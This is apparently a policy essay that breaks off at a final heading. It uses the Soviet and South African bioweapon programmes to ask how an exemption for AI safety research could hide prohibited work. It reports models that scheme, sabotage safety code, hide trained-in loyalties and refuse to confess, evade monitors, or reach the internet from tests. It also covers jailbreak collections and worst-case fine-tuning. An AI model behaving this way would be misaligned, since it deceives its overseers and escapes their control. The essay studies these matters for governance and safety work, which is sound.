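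Russia also demanded return visits. Its inspectors went to a Liverpool company that had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops, because they suspected it of making anthrax. The company let them look around and showed that it was doing nothing forbidden. The American drug company Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and admitted Russian inspectors only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The American drug industry's hostility to such visits contributed to the United States' decision in 2001 to reject inspections under the BWC.

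The talks ended in 1996. Foreigners gained access to many of Biopreparat's institutes through Western aid programs for converting them to civilian work, but Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

### Testimony and documents

Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from people who worked in Biopreparat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents, according to a summary by CISSM, a University of Maryland research center. Defectors may exaggerate their importance, and the Guardian reports that Pasechnik's information at first met with caution.

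On the central point, though, the documents support the defectors' account. Leitenberg concludes that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, which came to light in 2006, prove with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal program he was denying. In an interview, the director of the institute that Ovchinnikov once led praised him for persuading the leadership to act, and dated the resulting decrees to 1973, 1981 and 1985. The director called the work "biosecurity" but described much the same network of institutes and ministries as the defectors had.

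The testimony about the military's role is much weaker. Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the program, but even senior Biopreparat managers lacked the clearance to know how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. Zilinskas judges that no one from the Ministry of Defense has spoken truthfully about the ministry's role.

Davis told Frontline that putting living germs on an intercontinental missile was "an incredible achievement", but Leitenberg reports that no evidence of such a warhead has turned up. The weapons Leitenberg describes, sprays and small bombs dropped from aircraft, could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska.

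### How much the exemption helped

*Protection Pending* (Enemark, 2000) expresses the common view that legitimate protective research and related commercial work could provide cover for an offensive program. The Soviet case supports both points, but it supports the one about commercial work more strongly.

The Soviet Union concealed its military laboratories, its stockpiles and its test site on an island in the Aral Sea mainly by keeping them secret, not by using the exemption. In June 1975 the Soviet representative told the UN disarmament conference that his country had never had an offensive program and had no stocks to destroy. Only a few people had the special clearance needed to know otherwise.

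Biopreparat relied mainly on civilian industry for cover. Davis recalls that his hosts tried to describe things as pharmaceutical or biotechnological work, and called them "purely defensive" when that failed. Officials could also refuse to show something by calling it a commercial secret. The civilian excuses would have been available even under a treaty with no exception for defense, since every country needs medicines. Similarly, a government with a large commercial AI industry could hide prohibited development there without using an exemption for safety research.

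Soviet publications hardly mentioned the country's defensive program, which Zilinskas finds ironic because the BWC allowed such work. In 1987 the Soviet government did name the main Problem 5 institutes, including the one in Volgograd, in a declaration to the United Nations. An inspector who went to Volgograd would have found real defensive research, but the institute was also helping Obolensk to make weapons.

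The exemption helped Soviet officials deny weapons work even after outsiders had seen signs of it. Inspectors who found plague bacteria or smallpox virus still had to show what the pathogens were for. Weapons stockpiles were much harder to excuse. In discussions that began in November 1986, the Politburo considered destroying the stockpiles and keeping the rest of the program. Whatever the motive, this would have left mostly facilities and work that officials could present as industry or defense.

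The same excuse later helped Russian officials take back Yeltsin's admission. By 2006, according to Zilinskas, Russia's position at international meetings seemed to be that the Soviet Union had developed only defenses. Officials could say this without denying that the institutes existed or had worked with dangerous germs.

In 1993 Russia's foreign intelligence service listed signs that a country is developing biological weapons. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* points out that the list would have fitted the Soviet program. Some of the signs, such as high-security laboratories and equipment for studying airborne germs, would also fit a genuinely defensive program. Training troops to use biological weapons would not fit a defensive program, but evidence of it would have been in the armed forces, which the British and American teams never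 got to inspect.

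## How South Africa's Project Coast moved from a defensive mandate to weapons work

Soviet leaders expanded their program knowing that it broke the treaty. In the case of Project Coast, South Africa's secret chemical and biological program, there is strong evidence that superiors avoided asking questions while a few officers used the program to supply poisons. There is only weak evidence that it began purely as a program for protecting soldiers.

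South Africa ratified the BWC in 1975, and its defense minister approved Project Coast in 1981. The fullest account is Gould and Folb's *Project Coast* (2002), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. It draws on interviews with scientists, the June and July 1998 hearings of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC), and the criminal trial of Wouter Basson, the military doctor who ran the project. Gould and Folb had both worked on the commission's investigation, according to their earlier overview, *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (2000).

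### The mandate of 1981

In 1981 South African troops were fighting in Angola against forces backed by Cuba and the Soviet Union, and their generals said they feared a chemical attack. Niel Knobel, the surgeon-general who managed the project from 1988, later testified that the army had captured Cuban vehicles with air filters, along with gas masks and nerve gas antidotes. But Gould and Folb point out that such equipment was routine in Soviet vehicles. One soldier told them that a captured truck had caused alarm because it was mistaken for a decontamination vehicle, when it was actually for embalming. They found no reliable evidence of any chemical attack on South African troops, and the government's own expert had written in 1977 that there was no such threat.

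Constand Viljoen, who headed the armed forces in 1981, said the program was meant to protect troops and, after police shot schoolchildren in Soweto in 1976, to find ways of controlling crowds without live ammunition. So even the most favorable version of the mandate went beyond defense. A top secret paper that Basson wrote in 1989 listed offensive chemical and biological research among the project's objectives, along with covert support for special forces and the police. The generals had updated these objectives in 1988, so the list does not show what the minister thought he was approving in 1981.

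The order of events is more telling, because a government that mainly feared chemical attack would surely have bought protective suits first. Serious work on protective clothing began only after 1986, and troop training only in 1988. A member of an army medical unit in Angola in 1987 recalled that troops in the field had no protective suits and were to dig foxholes and cover themselves with their ponchos if they suspected a chemical attack.

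### The companies and their scientists

Basson traveled abroad in 1981 to study other countries' programs and reported that they used civilian front companies for offensive work. Gould and Folb say the Soviet, American and British programs did not do this, though Biopreparat came close. The minister authorized three such companies. Delta G Scientific did the chemical work, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories did the biological work and tested chemicals on animals, and Infladel handled money and administration. Protechnik, which tested protective clothing, was a private contractor founded by Jan Lourens, an engineer from Basson's military unit.

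The idea of drift fits Roodeplaat better than it fits the project as a whole. Roodeplaat was first proposed as a center for testing Delta G's products on animals, and it grew into a biological research laboratory. Its first director, the veterinarian Daan Goosen, testified that he knew it was meant to develop biological weapons. He and his colleagues agreed early on not to ask who the targets were. André Immelman, the head of research, said he began to doubt that the work was legitimate some time after the mid-1980s. Basson assured him that the State Security Council had approved every project, and Immelman accepted this although he had no idea what the council was. He came to realize that the poisons he supplied were probably killing people, and he resigned himself to it.

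Other scientists believed they could control how the military used their results. Schalk van Rensburg, a Roodeplaat director, oversaw research on a contraceptive vaccine. He said Basson had told him it was for women soldiers in an allied Angolan army. Goosen told the TRC that the plan was to give the vaccine to black South African women without their knowledge. Van Rensburg doubted Basson's explanation but carried on, partly because he thought a usable product was at least ten years away. The laboratory never produced one, although some newspapers reported that it had.

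### The defensive argument for making poisons

At Basson's trial, his lawyer argued that chemists had to make poisons to develop defenses against them, and that one line of work had been meant to protect important people. When asked whether he had foreseen the poison's use against enemies of the state, Klaus Psotta, the chemist who had made it, answered that it would have been almost impossible to imagine another purpose for mixing it with whisky, gin and tobacco.

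The lawyer's general point is sound, and Protechnik's work is an example. The company made small amounts of chemical warfare agents because it needed them to test suits and filters. It was still doing so in 2002, by which time South Africa had declared the laboratory under the Chemical Weapons Convention and international inspectors visited it regularly. Protechnik's staff used the agents to test equipment, whereas Psotta's work involved hiding poison in drinks.

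But even Protechnik did not keep to defensive work. Lourens told the TRC that the company had built a prototype chemical weapon for a foreign dealer. He said the company never delivered it and that he never reported the request to the military.

### How supervision failed

On paper, Project Coast had many supervisors. The head of the armed forces chaired a Co-ordinating Management Committee whose members included the surgeon-general and the chiefs of finance and intelligence. The heads of the army, air force and special forces joined later. Basson was the committee's secretary and its direct link to the companies.

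Knobel said that Basson reported to the committee only in broad terms because its members lacked the scientific background to discuss details. The committee usually met once a year, mostly to discuss the budget. General R. "Witkop" Badenhorst, the chief of intelligence from 1989 to 1991, never attended. A technical working group was supposed to plan the research, but Basson was its only constant member and many of the scientists had never heard of it. Knobel visited Delta G once, on a Sunday, and Roodeplaat twice, after hours.

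Basson also took orders from special forces, the police and military intelligence, often without Knobel's knowledge. The need-to-know rule kept each group from learning what the others had asked for. Even the project's security officer, who would normally have known everything, reported to Basson and had no access to his transactions.

Financial checks were no better. The trial judge summed up the committee's attitude as "We give the money. You bring the product." The internal auditor confirmed that payment forms had the right signatures. The external auditor relied on Basson's word and never inspected the facilities. When the military's inspector-general asked for an independent audit, Basson advised against it on security grounds. In 1992 the chief of finance, Vice-Admiral P. Murray, asked repeatedly for the project's contracts but never received them.

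Gould and Folb think senior officials probably wanted few checks so that they could deny knowledge later. That would explain why so many separate safeguards failed at once. It would also make "weak supervision" too mild a description, because some of the weakness would have been deliberate.

### What the laboratories made

The best-documented products are chemicals made in bulk. Delta G made about 20 tons of a tear gas stronger than the one the police had been using, and about a ton each of the street drugs methaqualone and MDMA (ecstasy). Officials described the drugs as agents for calming crowds, but Gould and Folb found that this could not explain such large amounts, and the purpose remains unknown.

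Roodeplaat made poisons and grew disease-causing bacteria in small quantities. Immelman kept a list of what he handed over in 1989, including contaminated food, drink and cigarettes. He testified that the recipients included police officers whom Basson had introduced to him. Basson said he had never seen the list and had thought the officers wanted drugs to incapacitate people. Lourens adapted everyday objects to deliver poison and buried them on his farm, where investigators dug them up. There is no evidence of large stocks of biological weapons. Roodeplaat's managers planned a bigger production plant but dropped the plan in 1989 for lack of money.

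Who used these products, and on whom, is much less certain. Members of covert military units testified that they had killed prisoners and colleagues with overdoses of medical drugs. The judge accepted that they had killed people but not that Basson had supplied the drugs. In 1989 someone poisoned the clothing of Frank Chikane, a church leader who opposed apartheid. Immelman said he had given police officers a poison and explained how to apply it to clothes, but nobody has proved that this poison was used on Chikane.

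Gould and Folb conclude that operatives used a biological agent at least once intending to harm a whole community. In 1989, they write, operatives contaminated a Namibian camp's water with cholera bacteria, but the attempt failed because the water was chlorinated. A later review, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, states that investigators never documented any use of South Africa's biological weapons. The two accounts differ mainly in how much weight they give to an operative's testimony.

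### Closure, declarations and trials

President F.W. de Klerk ordered in March 1991 that the project make no lethal chemical agents. James (2026), in *De Klerk shocked when Project Coast revealed as apartheid biological weapons programme*, reports that de Klerk suspended people involved in the project. By then the government was selling the two main companies to their managers on generous terms. Roodeplaat's second director, a dentist who said he knew nothing of its scientific work, told the TRC that he had invested 50,000 rand and received 4 million. The project officially closed in January 1995.

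In December 1993 South Africa told the other BWC parties, in its confidence-building report, that it had no past offensive biological program to declare and mentioned only defensive research in 1990 and 1992. The 1995 report repeated the denial but dated the defensive work to 1987–1992. Gould and Folb could not reconcile these statements with the scientists' testimony. The 1995 list of organisms studied included viruses, although Roodeplaat had neither the facilities nor the expertise to handle them.

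The full story came out largely by accident. In January 1997 police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in ecstasy, and trunks of project documents then turned up at an associate's home. His trial for murder conspiracies, fraud and drug offenses opened in October 1999. In April 2002 Judge Willie Hartzenberg acquitted him of all the remaining charges. Hartzenberg had ruled that the court had no jurisdiction over killings planned or carried out abroad, and he thought former operatives had implicated Basson to save themselves. On the fraud charges, he found that Basson had moved money in the military's interest and with its authority.

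Basson's acquittal did not establish that the program was defensive. Hartzenberg himself noted in 2000 that both sides agreed Basson had been ordered to develop offensive as well as defensive capacity. In *How Mbeki's NPA failed to hold Wouter Basson accountable*, James (2026) blames the acquittal on legal missteps, political caution and problems with the evidence.

South Africa's medical regulator found Basson guilty of unprofessional conduct in 2013, but a court set the proceedings aside in 2019 over apparent bias on the panel. His role is still disputed, and in September 2026 the Southern Africa Litigation Centre condemned a decision to give him a public platform to talk about the project.

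### Which controls would have caught it

Separate budgets for protection and research would probably have exposed the problem within a few years, because anyone checking the protection budget would have found hardly any suits or training. Delta G and Roodeplaat cost the project about 226 million rand, including the payments when they were sold. Protechnik's contracts from project funds between 1988 and 1993 came to just over 10 million rand. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, since the state arms company paid for some defensive work separately. Still, an auditor with the right to see contracts, count stock and stop payments would have found plenty to question. Badenhorst and Murray both noticed that something was wrong with the accounts, but neither could see the underlying records.

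Independent scientists could have caught the biological work sooner. Goosen testified that 177 of the 203 project files in Basson's trunks concerned biological weapons, and that only 34 of those dealt with antidotes or treatment. Roodeplaat had a review committee, chaired by van Rensburg, but its job was to judge whether animal experiments were justified, and van Rensburg was not allowed into the laboratory where they took place. Useful reviewers would have needed access to the laboratories and the authority to ask what each product was for.

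They would also have needed someone safe to tell. Lourens took his concerns about the poison devices to Knobel in 1993, and Knobel said that the offensive side was not his project. Lourens then went to the defense minister, who sent him back to Knobel. Knobel sent him to General Kat Liebenberg, the head of the armed forces, who told him, "You must remember those toys are mine, I want them back". The Independent reported that Van Rensburg testified to the TRC about death threats. A protected channel to a court or an outside investigator might have worked. Embedded evaluators at AI companies would need a similarly protected way to report outside the company.

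The TRC recommended that covert military work require approval from the defense minister and a second minister with an unrelated portfolio, and that auditors treat its spending like any other. The audit rule would have helped, but the second minister's approval probably would not have. Finance Minister Barend du Plessis attended the meeting that approved Delta G's sale, but testified that he had relied on information from the auditor-general. Nobody had told him that the company's director was the defense minister's nephew.

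Declarations to other states would not have exposed the project either, since South Africa filed false ones and the BWC had no inspectors to check them. A limit on quantities might have flagged the tons of tear gas and street drugs, but it would have missed Roodeplaat's poisons because assassinations require very small amounts.

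## The hazardous models and data that safety research produces

Just as Protechnik needed real chemical agents to test its suits, AI safety researchers need deceptive models to test a detector of deception. Their work therefore produces models, datasets, tools and written results that could do harm if someone stole, released or reused them. An agreement that exempts the research would also have to settle who may keep these materials and for how long.

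### Model organisms

An early example is "Sleeper Agents", which Anthropic published in January 2024. Researchers trained language models to act maliciously in secret and then tried to remove the behavior with alignment training, but some of the deception remained. A follow-up that April found that a simple check of a model's internal activity could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers could not have tested that check without the deceptive models.

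In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues adapted the data into 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The answers did not mention the flaws. Betley and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune (train further) OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the models then wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively, although they had been fine-tuned only on code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

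Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, extended the experiment to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They trained models on these answers and tested them on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behavior. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. In a model trained on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment.

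Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues followed with smaller model organisms in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes their training data as incorrect medical advice. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models of many sizes and with a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a set of extra numbers that changes a model's behavior without altering the original model, and rank 1 is the smallest kind.

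Researchers still build such models to test remedies. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), correcting a quarter of the training examples lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's rate of misaligned answers by 9 percentage points, while deleting a quarter made no clear difference.

Most of these models would do little harm outside a laboratory. A chatbot that recommends bank robbery, for example, gives little help to someone planning one. The effect may also be unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended on details as minor as the length of the training answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found it more predictable, but strongest on questions that resembled the training data. Either way, an attacker probably couldn't rely on such a model to behave maliciously.

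The danger grows when someone uses the model for real work. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, an AI safety researcher, describes a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When the company used it to help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

A model that hides its bad trait is a more serious hazard. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior in 35.5% of its attempts, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. If a government office unknowingly installed such a model,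 an audit could easily miss the hidden behavior.

Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data and the software that produced them so that others could improve the audits. The models are of little use to an attacker because the paper lists every hidden behavior. The software is more worrying because an attacker could adapt it to give a model a different loyalty that nobody has listed. Researchers nevertheless often release this kind of material openly. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published an open replication of an earlier model organism with a hidden objective.

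### Models tuned for the worst case

A company that lets people download a model cannot control what they train it to do. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

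The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it retained its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but it still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI compared the biology version with o3, an earlier model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. The hacking version hardly improved, and on simulated computer networks it failed every task unless the testers gave it hints.

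These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They are less reassuring about later models. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small downloadable models might reach the High level. The same experiment on such a model would produce something a criminal would want to steal, because the thief would not need the money or expertise to make it.

OpenAI has not shared the tuned models, and Wallace and colleagues described their method only in outline. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing. This is a sensible way to handle the models, but OpenAI chose it voluntarily. Under a treaty that relied on such choices, each developer would judge its own most dangerous products.

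### Test questions, attack prompts and practice networks

Evaluators write test questions to measure what a model knows about dangerous subjects, but a test with an answer key can also be used to teach those subjects. Wallace and colleagues trained their biology model on several public test sets, including WMDP, whose questions measure knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The harm from publishing any one set is probably modest, since most questions are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous skill.

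Some question sets are closer to actual hazardous information. OpenAI has one that covers all five stages of creating a biological threat, with detailed marking guides. For another, biologists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used themselves that nobody could find online. Keeping such questions off the internet protects the test as well as the public, because a model that has trained on them will get a misleadingly high score. But an outsider who wants to check a company's safety claims needs to see the questions.

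Red-teamers collect jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A criminal could reuse one immediately, with little skill and no AI chips. A company can block a known jailbreak on its own service, but not on copies of a model that people have downloaded.

Developers publish some of these attacks. In April 2024 Anthropic described one that worked on most large language models, including its competitors'. Sharing such findings can help developers defend their models. Later that year the company reported a way to block whole classes of new jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. In May 2026 it announced a collection of transcripts that exploit the blind spots of leading AI monitors. Developers can use the transcripts to repair the monitors, but a model trained on them might learn how to avoid detection.

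A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a practice computer network, where a model acts and software scores the result. Evaluators need the score to measure hacking ability, but a developer can use it as a reward to train the model to hack better. Wallace and colleagues trained their hacking model on 264 challenges from public competitions and kept harder ones for the test. The training improved the model only a little, but anyone who wanted to make a model better at hacking could use the same method.

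An environment can also fail to contain the model. AI agents under evaluation caused real incidents in 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes unauthorized actions online. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports four cases of models reaching the open internet from tests that one outside partner had built for Anthropic.

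### Written results

A paper that explains how to make a model misbehave helps people who want to do so. This is an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. A treaty would need publication rules to deal with it.

Written results about AI carry a second risk, because developers train new models on text from the internet. In January 2025 Anthropic published a study titled "Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking". Reward hacking means cheating to get a good score, and the documents discussed it without demonstrating it. AuditBench relied on a similar effect. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted a behavior in some of the models by training them on 40,000 invented documents about safety evaluations in which a fictitious AI had shown that behavior.

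Fiction may have the same influence. Anthropic has argued, according to The Jerusalem Post, that models trained on stories of AIs rebelling against shutdown may do the same. The company responded partly by adding stories in which AIs behave well under pressure.

The effect is a better argument for labeling risky documents clearly than for keeping them secret, and it doesn't mean that safety researchers should stop publishing. The AuditBench models trained on a concentrated set of 40,000 documents, whereas a few papers make up a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. Developers can also filter such papers out.

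### Why compute limits miss most artifacts

The proposals for AI agreements mostly regulate large training runs, and most hazardous artifacts need only small ones. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations for each parameter and each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, also called its weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Suppose a researcher trains a model organism with 14 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 400 tokens each, or 2.4 million tokens in all. By the author's own arithmetic, the cost is

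6 × (14 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^6) ≈ 2 × 10^17 FLOP.

The draft by Scher and colleagues begins monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, about 50,000 times as much.

The example is small, but real experiments are not much larger. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tested each of their ideas by training a model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip. At roughly 10^15 operations a second, that comes to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, still some 5,000 times below the line. The 70-billion-parameter AuditBench models cost more. If the 40,000 documents averaged 1,000 tokens, implanting one behavior would have taken about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 600 times below it. (These are also the author's estimates.)

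Worst-case tuning can be an exception. At three dollars an hour, a million dollars rents about 330,000 chip-hours. Even at a tenth of full speed, the chips would perform about 10^23 operations, well above the monitoring line and close to the draft's limit on further training of existing models. An attacker with the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed would therefore have to hide from inspectors, and an honest company repeating their experiment at that scale would need permission. But just removing a model's refusals can cost far less, and people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models by 2025.

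Governments could lower the compute threshold, but a threshold of 10^17 FLOP would cover a few minutes' work on a single chip, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly every university department that trains language models. It would still not cover jailbreaks, test questions or papers, because writing them requires no training run. Compute limits therefore do not cover most hazardous artifacts, and a government that wants to control those artifacts needs separate rules.

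### What legal status a treaty could give them

A treaty could ban a hazardous model or dataset, license the people who hold it, require them to destroy it after use, or leave it unregulated. Rules for dangerous germs use all these approaches.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans devices designed for hostile delivery of biological agents, even when they are meant for defense, on the grounds that most have no peaceful use. Few AI artifacts lack a peaceful use. For example, a product should not have a hidden loyalty, but auditors need models that do to practice on. A ban on release would be easier to justify than a ban on possession. If an AI treaty prohibited publishing the weights of models tuned for weapons work, OpenAI could still have run its gpt-oss experiment, since it never meant to publish the tuned weights.

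Governments usually control dangerous germs through licensing. In the United States, a laboratory that holds a listed pathogen must register with the government, put its staff through security checks, keep an inventory, admit inspectors and report any theft or loss. The rules exempt some weakened strains, including the anthrax strain used in livestock vaccines.

A treaty on AI could make a similar distinction. A small model that gives bad car advice would need no license, whereas a leading model tuned to help with biological weapons would. Detailed guides for grading answers to weapons questions might need one too. The requirement should depend on what the artifact enables someone to do rather than on how well a model behaves, since even a perfectly obedient model may be dangerous. Few organizations can make the most dangerous artifacts, so the number of licenses would be manageable.

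A list of hazardous datasets would be much harder to write. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can look harmless to an automated monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. (Anthropic never deployed the resulting models.) *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that examples with little effect in one training set can, in another, create a hidden backdoor, which is a bad behavior that a particular cue sets off. A licensing office that examined each dataset separately could approve every part of a harmful combination.

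Destruction after use also has precedents. An American hospital laboratory that identifies a listed germ in a patient's sample has seven days to destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory. But temporary holdings can become permanent, as happened with smallpox. Since the mid-1980s, only two official collections of the virus have remained, one in Atlanta and one in Russia. The Russian collection moved from Moscow to Koltsovo, the former Biopreparat site, in 1994. Governments have repeatedly postponed destroying the virus because some scientists still want it for work on vaccines and drugs.

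AI developers would have similar reasons to keep a worst-case model. They could test future safeguards on it, and an outside auditor might need it to check their claims. A fixed retention period, renewable only with an outsider's approval, would give the auditor time without allowing the company to keep the model by default.

Model weights are harder to secure than germs because they are easy to copy. A 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a memory stick. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place, and the inventory still looks complete. An inspector can watch a laboratory delete a model without learning whether another copy exists. Germ inventories fail too. In 2014 American government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. But a germ thief has to keep the culture alive and know how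 to grow it, while stolen weights do not decay and can run on rented chips. Germs are worse in one respect, since an escaped virus can spread without help and a stolen model does nothing until someone runs it.

Although models are easy to copy, destroying one can still be useful. If a worst-case model that cost a million dollars to tune is deleted, a criminal who had not already stolen it would have to pay to make another. Deleting a small model organism achieves almost nothing if the training data remain, because anyone can use them to remake it in minutes. Even a fragment of the data may be enough. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that one selection of 5% of the harmful examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size produced only 20%.

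Rules for expensive artifacts have to apply before the first copy leaves the lab. They have to limit access to a short list of people, keep the artifacts on machines without an internet connection, and require a record of every transfer. These rules would do nothing about artifacts that are already public. Anyone can download the AuditBench models and the data behind them, and no license can recall those copies.

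## How prohibited AI development could pass as safety work

Even if governments could keep hazardous models locked up, permitted research might still make AI more capable. This could happen in at least five ways, most of which do not require anyone to lie, because honest safety work can produce forbidden progress as a by-product.

### Elicitation

Testers start with a finished model and end up with a score, a stronger version of the model, and a method that may also strengthen other models. They can do all of this in good faith, since a tester who stopped early would be doing the job badly.

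Capability testing also has no natural end. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers a rule against developing models that can automate AI research. To enforce it, evaluators would probably have to fine-tune a model to see how well it could do such research. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, so a laboratory could always argue for another round of training. If the model then became able to automate AI research, the evaluators would have built the system that the rule forbids.

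Tuning a model to test how dangerous it could become may add little capability. When OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the model's biology scores rose substantially but its hacking scores hardly changed. A regulator also needs only the scores, so an agreement could allow the measurement and forbid any other use of the tuned model. A laboratory that secretly used that model to develop its next system would be acting in bad faith.

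### Tests that double as training material

Developers can train on the questions and simulated tasks that evaluators write to measure how dangerous a model is. Scher includes high-quality training environments in the data that advance AI, and suggests keeping them from spreading.

Evaluators also have to keep making harder tests. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* notes that tasks become too easy as models improve, so researchers have to choose new ones for each model. A safety program would therefore regularly produce tasks just beyond what current models can do, which are often the most useful tasks for training.

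A test's role can change, as happened with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its creators hoped it would support experiments in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA as a measure of general knowledge to compare safety tests against.

Even if the people who write a safety test are honest, someone else may later train a model on it. A developer could also claim to be commissioning safety tests when it mainly wants training material. Scher expects that it would be hard to define in an agreement which improvements in training data to forbid.

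### Alignment methods that improve the product

The best-known historical case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. The resulting model does more of what its users want, which can make it safer and easier to sell.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 as alignment research. He thought researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems until they had basic solutions working. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT. Christiano (2023) answered critics who said this work had sped up dangerous AI in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

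One critic replied that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, and gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano answered that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well, and that the public would soon have noticed how capable language models had become anyway. Neither had a measurement to support their view, and they disagreed mainly about what would have happened without RLHF.

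Christiano's answer would be much weaker under an agreement. If capabilities teams had to stop work, somebody else would no longer be about to make the same discovery. A spillover that is small compared with today's progress could then make up most of the remaining progress.

An exemption for "alignment research" that doesn't define "alignment" would also cover a lot of ordinary product development. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one common meaning of the word, on which an AI is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks that users give it. Aligning a system in this sense means making it better at tasks, so a company could sincerely claim the exemption for this kind of work.

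### Automated safety research

Several companies want AI agents to do alignment research. The usual reason, given in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, is that safety will fall behind if huge numbers of AIs improve capabilities while safety research still depends on human labor.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The strong model scored 0 if it ended up no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier research and reached 0.23.

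Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had a place to run code, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored its ideas. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding. But Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

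Hardly anything in this set-up was specific to safety. The agents needed computers, some background knowledge and a metric to improve. If the metric had been training efficiency, the same agents would have been doing capabilities research. Even the original problem has commercial value, because a developer that could train strong models well on poor-quality feedback would need fewer experts.

Capabilities research may suit such agents better. Anthropic chose a problem with a single objective score and says that most alignment problems are less tidy. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, because developers can judge it by objective measures such as revenue. Carlsmith thought this very possible.

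Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. If this is right, the same agents could produce unreliable safety results and real capability gains.

A laboratory can build research agents for safety in good faith. Someone would have to deliberately redirect them to prohibited work, but the laboratory might not need to buy or build anything new. An exemption that covers only the use of existing agents is therefore less risky than one that also lets laboratories develop better ones.

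### Large training runs

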